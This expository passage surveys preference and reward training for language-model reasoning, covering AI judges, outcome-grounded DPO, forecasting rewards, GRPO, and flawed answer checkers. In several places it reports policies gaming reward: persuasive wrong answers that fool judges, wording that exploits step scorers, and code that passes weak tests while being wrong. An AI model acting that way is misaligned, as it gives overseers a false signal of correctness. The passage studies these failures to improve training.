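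### Whether judges score plausibility

Zhou argues that a reference-free judge scores how plausible an answer is, not whether it is correct. Such a judge has only the text and whatever it can work out from it. If it doesn't work out the answer, it has to rely on how convincing the text looks. The policy can write wrong answers that look convincing, and training rewards it when the judge accepts them, so it learns to write them more often.

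The assumption that the judge doesn't work out the answer is doubtful. Zhou's own experiment shows that it can, because the commit-first judge almost never accepted a wrong answer, even though it had no reference answer either. The missing reference therefore can't be the whole explanation. It also matters whether the judge solves the problem itself and whether its solution is correct.

Judges that reason before their verdict often write their own solution to compare with the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in *Variation in Verification*, where they had 15 models judge one another's answers. Writing a solution helped only when that solution was right. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where the judge rejected a right answer.

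Those judges also missed more of the mistakes made by stronger models. On mathematics problems that every model got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. The weaker model often made obvious errors, such as contradicting itself. The stronger one might miss a case early on and then reason consistently. This supports the plausibility argument, since a coherent solution can persuade even a judge that reasons. But Qwen2.5-72B may also have accepted the stronger model's wrong answers because it made the same mistakes when it tried the problems itself.

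If plausibility sways judges because they don't solve the problem, it should sway them less when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judging improved accuracy, using 37 models and nine tasks. Judging helped most with sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and less with questions that depend on knowledge, much as Song and colleagues had found for trivia.

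Models gained least from judging their own answers. Judges accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled those of the model being judged, so a self-rewarding loop is the least favourable case. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves partly because they often check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

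Even an easy check helps only if the judge does it. Anyone can verify that 5 + 8 + 28 isn't 31, but a judge that immediately replies "Yes" or "No" can't write out the sum first. Many important questions have no easy check. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematics problems, the vast majority of such problems require a general proof rather than an object, such as a number or a graph, that a program could test.

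### Stronger judges

The judges in both training experiments were small, and stronger models are much better at finding errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, was between 76.6% and 87.7%. Guessing would score 50%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and may do better.

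In some of the remaining mistakes, the judge repeated the flawed step and approved it. In others, it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and then accepted the proof as if it had included that argument. All the models made both kinds of mistake. In the second kind, the judge may be able to repair the proof and still fail to detect that it needed repair.

One stricter, step-by-step prompt brought acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models, but it made them reject so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues got better results by combining specialised prompts. They ran the judge 12 times, using prompts for different kinds of error, and accepted a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. Unlike Zhou's panel, this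 judge had instructions on where to look for errors, which may be why combining the prompts helped. But the proofs were fixed, and nobody had trained a policy to produce proofs that the judge would accept.

Frontier judges also rely too much on other information they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges used a record to help check whether documents were up to date. When the record was incomplete, they missed faults they could have found in the documents themselves. Warning GPT-5.5 and Gemini that the record was incomplete restored most or all of the lost detections, but false alarms also returned. Scores from an earlier evaluation can influence judges similarly. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced that influence in the one case tested.

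AI judges can accept flawed proofs even when they are given a reference answer. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking guide with each proof they judged. When all three had to agree, 85.5% of the proofs they accepted had also passed human grading, so about one in seven had not. A policy trained on those verdicts would earn some reward for flawed proofs.

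These results make it likely that a stronger judge would leave a smaller gap, as it did in Wang's experiment. They don't show how small the gap would stay during training, because the judges assessed answers from policies that hadn't been trained against them. In Wang's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before the policy was trained and 47% by the end of training.

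## Choosing pairs by checked outcomes

In Wang's experiment, a judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A program that compares the final number with the right answer, 41, would reject it however convincing the working looked. Outcome grounding uses such checks to label preference pairs. A check may compare an answer with a known one, run a program on tests, or use the result of a real event.

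### What counts as outcome grounding

Let $o$ be a fact about the question, and $v(y,o)$ the result of checking an answer $y$ against it. For a mathematics problem, $o$ is the known final answer, and $v$ is 1 if the policy's final answer matches it and 0 if not. For a programming problem, $o$ is a set of tests, and $v$ is 1 if the program passes them all. For a forecast, $o$ is what happened, and $v$ measures how close the forecast came. A pair is outcome-grounded when

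$$v(y_c,o) > v(y_r,o)$$

and $o$ does not come from the policy's own answers.

The last condition rules out majority voting, which uses the policy's most common answer as the answer key. A judge that sees the correct answer meets the condition, but its verdict can still depend on how the rest of the text is written. That hardly matters when the judge only has to recognise that 2/4 equals 0.5, which ordinary software can also do. It matters more for long proofs. Grayzel's judges accepted some flawed ones even though they had a correct proof for comparison.

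Outcome grounding also differs from grading the steps of a solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which score each step, from outcome reward models, which score the whole solution. Both are trained models, so even an outcome reward model only estimates whether a solution is right. A grounded label depends on the actual result, but it applies to the whole solution, so training makes the bad steps in a chosen solution more probable along with the good ones. Liu and colleagues report that step scores often help to pick the best of several solutions. The advantage of step scores is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit errors in them.

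An AI model can help check outcomes without judging the policy's answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash read later news reports to determine whether events had happened. Gemini never saw the policy's forecasts, so the policy couldn't influence it by writing more persuasively. The researchers therefore treat Gemini's mistakes as noise. This is mostly reasonable, but if a model too often concluded that events hadn't happened, its labels would systematically favour low forecasts.

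### Who supplies the key

With outcome grounding, nobody has to judge which of two answers is better, but someone still has to write the answer key, the tests, or a forecasting question precise enough for an event to settle it.

Tests for code can be written by another model or by the model being trained. According to *CodeDPO* (2024), the early method *PLUM* used tests written by GPT-4. *CodeDPO* instead has the model being trained generate and validate its own tests. These tests are only a partly independent check, because the model may misunderstand the problem in the same way when it writes the program and the test. *DSTC* (2024) also uses self-written tests. In 36.9% of its pairs, both programs passed or both failed independent tests, so those tests didn't find the difference that the label recorded.

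Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, labelled programs using the tests from two public sets of programming problems. The policy completed eight programs for each problem, and the researchers kept at most one that passed and one that failed. DPO on these whole-program labels did little for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had a lot of training, raising its score on the HumanEval benchmark from 68.9% to 69.5% and leaving its score on a harder benchmark at 5.4%.

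The researchers got better results by also testing each function in a program separately. A larger model wrote these tests, and the researchers kept only those that a correct reference program passed. When they replaced the test results with verdicts from an AI judge, which read the functions instead of running them, the judge marked too many working functions as faulty, and the trained models did worse.

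### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known early use of outcome grounding with DPO is *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024). They started with Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the key. The researchers then formed ten pairs per problem, with a right solution as the chosen answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs, had the new model write fresh solutions to the same problems, and repeated the process.

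The loss has an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{|y_c|}$$

The first term is the DPO loss with margin $m$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen, correct solution, divided by that solution's length in tokens, $|y_c|$. The second term counters likelihood displacement by penalising any drop in the probability of that solution.

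The extra term's influence relative to DPO grows during training. With their settings, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, and a solution of 200 tokens, the extra term pushes the chosen solution up with a strength of 0.005 per nat, a tenth of DPO's initial push. This strength stays constant, while DPO's push fades as the policy separates the two solutions. The two pushes are equal at a gap of about 29 nats, and beyond that the policy is mostly imitating right solutions.

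On GSM8K, DPO alone made the chosen solutions less probable, while adding the extra term made them more probable. Imitation alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
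|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitating right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with extra term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Four rounds | 81.6 | – | – |

Training for a second round on newly generated solutions helped more than adding pairs to the first round. Accuracy on GSM8K was 78.0% after the second round, compared with 74.8% after a single round with twice as many pairs.

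The gains also seem to go beyond sharpening. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model gave 70.7% on GSM8K, 82.9% on ARC-Challenge and 18.8% on MATH, and a single answer from the trained model did better on all three. However, the chosen answers for GSM8K included the dataset's human-written solutions, so the model wasn't learning only from its own answers on that benchmark.

These scores are now dated, since the 4-billion-parameter model that served as Zhou's judge in 2026 could solve about 93% of GSM8K questions. The extra term may not always be needed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, it didn't help when the policy kept writing new solutions during training, because the chosen solutions didn't lose much probability anyway.

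### How many problems give a pair

A problem gives a pair only if the policy gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. If the policy solves it with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of a usable pair from $n$ attempts is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, eight attempts have about a 90% chance of including both a success and a failure to pair. In the other 10% of cases, all eight attempts almost always fail. If the policy solves the problem only 1% of the time, the chance of getting a pair is about 8%.

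| Success rate on one attempt | Usable pair from 8 attempts | From 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 26% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 96% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With outcome grounding, the policy therefore learns mainly about problems it can already solve sometimes. Applying the formula to a policy's average success rate usually overstates the number of pairs. For example, a policy that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 25%, but it gives no pairs.

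A policy can produce fewer pairs as it improves. Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs from the science questions in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the policy got fewer questions wrong. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch produced no pair.

One remedy is to sample more answers to hard problems and fewer to easy ones, as in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026). But if only 1% of attempts succeed, a 90% chance of getting a pair takes about 230 attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also argues that right answers found only after many attempts are more likely to be false positives. Adding a human-written solution, as Pang and colleagues did, guarantees a right answer for the pair, though it may be unlike anything the policy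 would write.

### Ranking forecasts by what happened

Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether Narendra Modi would win re-election. They used the 9,800 that had resolved by mid-December 2024 for training and the 2,300 later ones for testing.

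The policies were Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 14 billion parameters. They received news summaries gathered 14 days before a question resolved, and wrote out their reasoning and a probability. Each policy answered every training question twice. If the two probabilities were the same, it tried again up to four times. This gave pairs for 9,427 questions.

The researchers ranked the two forecasts by $|p-o|$, the distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For an event that didn't happen, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. They trained each policy on its pairs with DPO. They also trained control models on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels, to find out whether the models were just benefiting from the news and reasoning in the training text.

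The table shows Brier scores, the average of $(p-o)^2$, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Training | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| DPO with random labels | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| DPO with outcome labels | 0.200 | 0.197 |

The scores improved by 7% to 10% over the untrained models and by about 7% over the controls, and all these differences were statistically significant. Both trained models were about as accurate as GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 0.196. The improvement over the controls is good evidence that the policies learned something from the outcomes themselves. In the mathematics experiment by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, even preferring wrong solutions to right ones raised the policy's score.

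The trained models also made bolder forecasts. The share of DeepSeek's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, and the share that missed by more than 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4's forecasts changed similarly. The extra boldness helped on these questions, but training on these labels would have encouraged it even if it hadn't.

### Why ranking pushes forecasts to extremes

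Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a policy makes two forecasts, 10% and 30%. The event fails to happen 70% of the time, and the 10% forecast is then closer to the outcome, so the correct forecast loses 70% of the comparisons. A forecast of 0% would beat 10% just as often. In general, the lower of two forecasts wins more often when the event is less likely than not, and the higher one wins more often when it is more likely than not.

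Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 70% of comparisons implies a reward difference of about 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, training to the optimum would raise the policy's odds of writing 10% instead of 30% by a factor of about 4,800. Actual training raises the odds far less, but more data wouldn't correct the direction of the change.

Ranking the two forecasts by Brier score wouldn't help, because it puts them in the same order as $|p-o|$. What the label loses is the size of the difference:

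| Forecast | Loss if it doesn't happen (70%) | Loss if it happens (30%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The 10% forecast wins often by a little and loses occasionally by a lot. A win–lose label counts each of these results equally.

Later work uses the score itself as a reward, which keeps the size of the difference. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability. If that probability is $q$, the average loss for a forecast $p$ is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p=q$.

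Even with a proper reward, training can favour the wrong forecast if the method rescales the reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two forecasts, the rescaled rewards are always +1 and −1, however much the original rewards differ. In the example above, the 10% forecast would receive an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training would favour it. Without the division, its average would be −0.02, and training would favour the 30% forecast. Larger groups retain more information about the differences, but the division still shrinks the penalty for a rare, large mistake.

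Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of a policy's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although the policy sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. After the researchers added penalties for such text and trained on about 100,000 questions, the version without the division had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.215 for the starting model and 0.151 for the market's prices.

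In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-32B with the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell from 0.217 to 0.104. It also beat an untrained model with seven times as many parameters, which had a Brier score of 0.211.

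The choice of proper scoring rule may also matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with each of five rules. All five improved the Brier score, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. The calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic rule, but only to 0.095 with a rule that gives most weight to probabilities near 50%. The main comparison used one run per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

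Most of these forecasters trained on past events with a fixed set of news articles. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which agents gather their own information about future events and receive rewards once the outcomes are known.

### Why grounding should help

Choosing pairs by checked outcomes assumes that a grounded label doesn't depend on how persuasive an answer is. Rewriting a wrong solution to look more plausible can raise a judge's score, but the final answer is still wrong, so the label doesn't change. These labels therefore don't reward persuasiveness by itself, and training on them shouldn't increase it as training with the reference-free judges did.

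The policy can still pick up features that happen to be more common in right answers, such as length. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, answers tended to grow longer when a reward model supplied the scores. Checking mathematics answers removed the reward model's bias towards length, but in some runs the answers' length collapsed and accuracy fell too.

Choosing pairs this way also assumes that the policy can learn something useful from the difference between its right and wrong answers. The evidence for this varies with the setting. Labels from the answer key raised accuracy by only about 3 points in Zhou's short runs, while Pang and colleagues gained 26 points on GSM8K over four rounds. Pang's policy started with plenty of room to improve and was trained on far more pairs.

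Checking outcomes also helps mainly with the tasks the check covers. In *Bridging Offline and Online*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on chat prompts scored by a reward model lowered its score on a set of MATH problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training only on checked mathematics raised that score to 58.7%, but improved its score on a chat benchmark much less than chat training did. Training on both gave 57.3% in mathematics and a larger chat gain than training on mathematics alone. Developers can therefore use checks where they exist and a reward model elsewhere in the same run.

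### From pairs to verifiable rewards

If a program can check each answer, developers don't need pairs. They can use the result directly as the reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and train with a method such as GRPO. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO gives each right answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All eight answers contribute to the update, whereas ordinary DPO would use one right answer and one wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. DPO can't use such a problem either, because there is no right answer to pair with a wrong one.

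The two methods are closely related. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a few simplifications, GRPO moves the policy along

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that are right, and each $\bar g$ is the average direction that would make the right or wrong answers more probable. This is the same as averaging over every pair of a right and a wrong answer, and DPO pushes each pair in the same direction. The methods differ in how much weight they give each pair.

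*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses that difference to prove that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent. In its example, two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only answers in the group, GRPO gives them weights that differ by 2.0. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces the difference to 0.89. In DPO, the weight of a pair depends on how well the policy already separates its two answers, not on the other answers in the group.

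*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this similarity by running GRPO with only two answers per problem. The model is then updated only when one answer is right and the other wrong, so the method becomes a form of online preference training. It kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 answers and took 21% of the training time. This suggests that GRPO works mainly by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, and doesn't need the precise estimate of average reward that a large group provides.

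### Online DPO against GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* has the most informative comparison. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote new solutions. The table shows accuracy on three test sets.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
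| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, copy never updated | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, updated every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Fresh solutions mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Updating the copy every 100 steps gave about the same accuracy as updating it at every step. Less frequent updates also make training easier to organise, because the copy can write many solutions in parallel. Training DPO on every right–wrong pair in a group, or combining the DPO and GRPO losses, made no substantial difference.

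Other comparisons are less conclusive. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote plans for an agent. The agent succeeded on 21% of instructions when the planner was trained with DPO and 18% when it was trained with GRPO, a difference of only nine instructions. The researchers suggest that DPO suited the task because the planner only had to rank plans for the same instruction, and rewards varied widely in size between instructions. *Mining or Synthesis?* reports lower scores for GRPO than for DPO on a very small Qwen model, but the GRPO training used 7,500 easier problems, while the DPO training used 40,000 of mixed difficulty.

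In the Llama mathematics runs, online DPO and GRPO both made the policy's choice of words much less varied as training went on, and adding a reward for variety did not reliably prevent this. A policy that writes nearly the same solution every time is more likely to get all its attempts at a problem right or all of them wrong, which gives either method less to learn from.

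## What an outcome check misses

A coat costs £50. A shop takes 10% off, which is £5, and the customer then uses a £5 voucher, so the customer pays £40. Suppose a model writes that 10% off means £10 off and that this discount already includes the voucher, so the customer pays £40. The first mistake takes off £5 too much and the second £5 too little, so they cancel. A program that compares only the final number with the answer key marks the solution as right.

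Suppose the policy's other attempt handles the discount and the voucher correctly but ends with 45 − 5 = 35. The check marks it wrong, so the two attempts form an outcome-grounded pair with the bad method chosen and the good one rejected. DPO compares whole solutions, so it pushes the policy towards treating 10% as £10 and leaving out vouchers. On an £80 coat, that method gives £70 instead of £67.

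### How often right answers hide faulty reasoning

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. On 146 competition problems with a definite answer, 80.1% of the answers were right, but only 49.6% of those had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

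Other estimates vary widely. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), three leading models had similar final-answer accuracy on one set of contest problems, but only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, notably fewer than for the other two. In *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts read answers to college-level science and engineering questions and found that 16.98% had the right result but a flawed derivation. *PRIME* illustrates this with a solution that uses the formula for a circle's circumference, $2\pi r$, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. The result, $4\pi$, is also the correct area.

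Part of the variation depends on how strict the graders are. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 faults in right-answer solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model. In 73, the model relied on something true for that problem without justifying it, for example by dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero. A grader who expects a full proof will count these as faults, but one who only wants a number may not. Another 22 were coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 15, the mistake didn't affect the answer.

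The last 21 were "miracle steps", in which the correct result appears with no valid derivation. The model may have remembered some of these answers. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other faults.

Stronger models less often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had got right only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now do well in contests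 that grade the whole proof. The 2025 figures are therefore probably too high for current frontier models, but they may still be a fair guide to the small models trained in most published experiments.

### Why training can still favour sound reasoning

Faulty solutions among the chosen answers don't necessarily make a policy's reasoning worse. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a short argument for this. Let a share $c$ of the policy's solutions be sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability $q_s$ and faulty ones with probability $q_f$. With a large group of answers, the average weight that GRPO gives each kind is

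$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-c)(q_s-q_f)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-c\,(q_s-q_f)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning gains whenever it reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound solutions and 30% of the faulty ones reach the right answer. A third of the right answers then come from faulty reasoning, but training still favours sound solutions on average, with a mean weight of +0.72 for sound solutions and −0.48 for faulty ones. DPO also favours sound reasoning. If a developer pairs right answers with wrong ones at random, the preferred solution is sound and the rejected one faulty in 61% of pairs, and the reverse is true in only 3%.

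The argument's weakness is that it averages over all faults. A particular shortcut becomes more likely if it reaches the right answer more often than the policy's average, here 54%. A shortcut that worked 80% of the time would get a weight of +0.52. Recalling a memorised answer could easily be such a shortcut.

The researchers also compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training with outcome rewards, counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The trained model did better for every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks, so this is weaker evidence than full human grading.

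Training can also make a model's answers depend less on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, by cutting the model's reasoning short at successive points and measuring how much its answer changed. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

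On the tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it to reason. The reasoning reliably became more important only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Two remedies worked. One was a short stage of training the model to imitate good reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the other was adding the two measures to the reward, which kept accuracy about the same.

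### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Process supervision is training on judgements of the reasoning as well as the result. In *PRIME*, a policy earned a reward only if its final answer was right and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, also judged the derivation sound. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 41.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.1% when rewarded for the answer alone. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 47.1% and 43.2%, but its score on one science benchmark was lower with process supervision, at 31.6% compared with 41.3%.

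GPT-OSS-120B caught only 45.9% of the correct answers that had flawed derivations, so a mediocre judge can apparently be useful here. The design probably helps, because the judge can only withhold a reward that the answer check would have given, so a persuasive wrong answer still gets no reward.

Mang and colleagues dropped the answer check from the reward. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking guide for each problem and trained a small model to score whole solutions against it from 0 to 10. Compared with training on final answers, this cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. On a hard 2024 contest, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer became more common, probably because the solutions were longer. Gemini also graded the final solutions, but a comparison with human grading showed no sign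 that it favoured the new policy.

Process supervision takes much more work than comparing two numbers, because someone has to decide what counts as a step and then label each one. Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score steps directly would take about 200 calls per problem (ten solutions of 20 steps each), while a marking guide takes one. The labels can also be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) put the error rate at about 20% in PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels.

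Policies can exploit a step scorer too. In one experiment the survey covers, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, so a large part of the gain had come from wording. In another experiment, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

### Pairs built at the first wrong step

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, need only the answer key to locate mistakes. They take a wrong solution and have the policy finish it four times from each step. The first step from which no attempt reaches the right answer is the "first pit". In the new preference pair they build, the prompt is the problem plus the steps before the pit, the rejected answer is the pit alone, and the chosen answer is a continuation from just before the pit that reached the right result.

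In the example with 45 − 5 = 35, the policy could probably still reach the correct answer if it continued from the line with £45, but not from the line with £35. Only the £35 line would be the rejected answer, so DPO would no longer make the correct handling of the discount and the voucher less likely.

| Pairs used to train DeepSeek-Math 7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole right solution over whole wrong one | 74.83% | 34.92% |
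| Right continuation over the first pit | 78.47% | 37.68% |
| Right continuation over the pit and everything after it | 75.89% | 36.82% |

The last row suggests that pushing down the steps after the mistake does harm, perhaps because many of them follow logically from it.

Four attempts are a rough test. If the policy finishes correctly from a sound step only 30% of the time, all four attempts fail 24% of the time, and the method then marks the sound step as a mistake. But using up to 32 attempts didn't improve a Mistral model trained this way. The larger problem is that the method looks for mistakes only in solutions with a wrong answer, so it would never examine the £40 solution with two errors. The continuations it chooses can also contain errors that cancel out.

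Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, compare right answers with one another. They had four language models list the facts needed for each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and kept about 112,000 facts. An evaluator model then measured each solution's knowledge precision, the share of the facts it uses that are correct, and its knowledge recall, the share of the listed facts that it uses. For DPO, they chose the right answer with the highest precision and rejected the wrong answer with the lowest, using recall to break ties. Preferring low recall trained a model to reason more briefly without losing accuracy.

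Precision does little to distinguish one right answer from another, though. Llama-3-8B's precision averaged 98.6% on questions it got right and 81.1% on those it got wrong, so ties among right answers must be common. A bad inference or an arithmetic error also won't show up in a list of facts.

### When the check is wrong

Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of right answers. They could fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, for example. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways.

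When an outcome check wrongly rejects a right answer, it can produce a pair in which both answers are right, and the policy then learns only to prefer one notation over another. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by using a small language model to recheck every rejected answer, which raised a policy's average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%. When they fine-tuned the small model to recognise right answers more reliably, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the model accepted.

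Tests for code tend to err in the other direction, by passing wrong programs. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use [9, 4, 7] and [5, 2]. A program that always returns the first number passes both, and so does one that recognises these two lists and returns 9 or 5. According to Gupta and Joshi, giving the HumanEval benchmark 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

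Writing more tests can help, but they need checking too. When language models wrote extra tests for software repairs, 61.9% of them wrongly rejected a repair known to be correct. Nechnech and colleagues avoided this by keeping only tests that a correct program passed.

### Mistakes a policy can learn to cause

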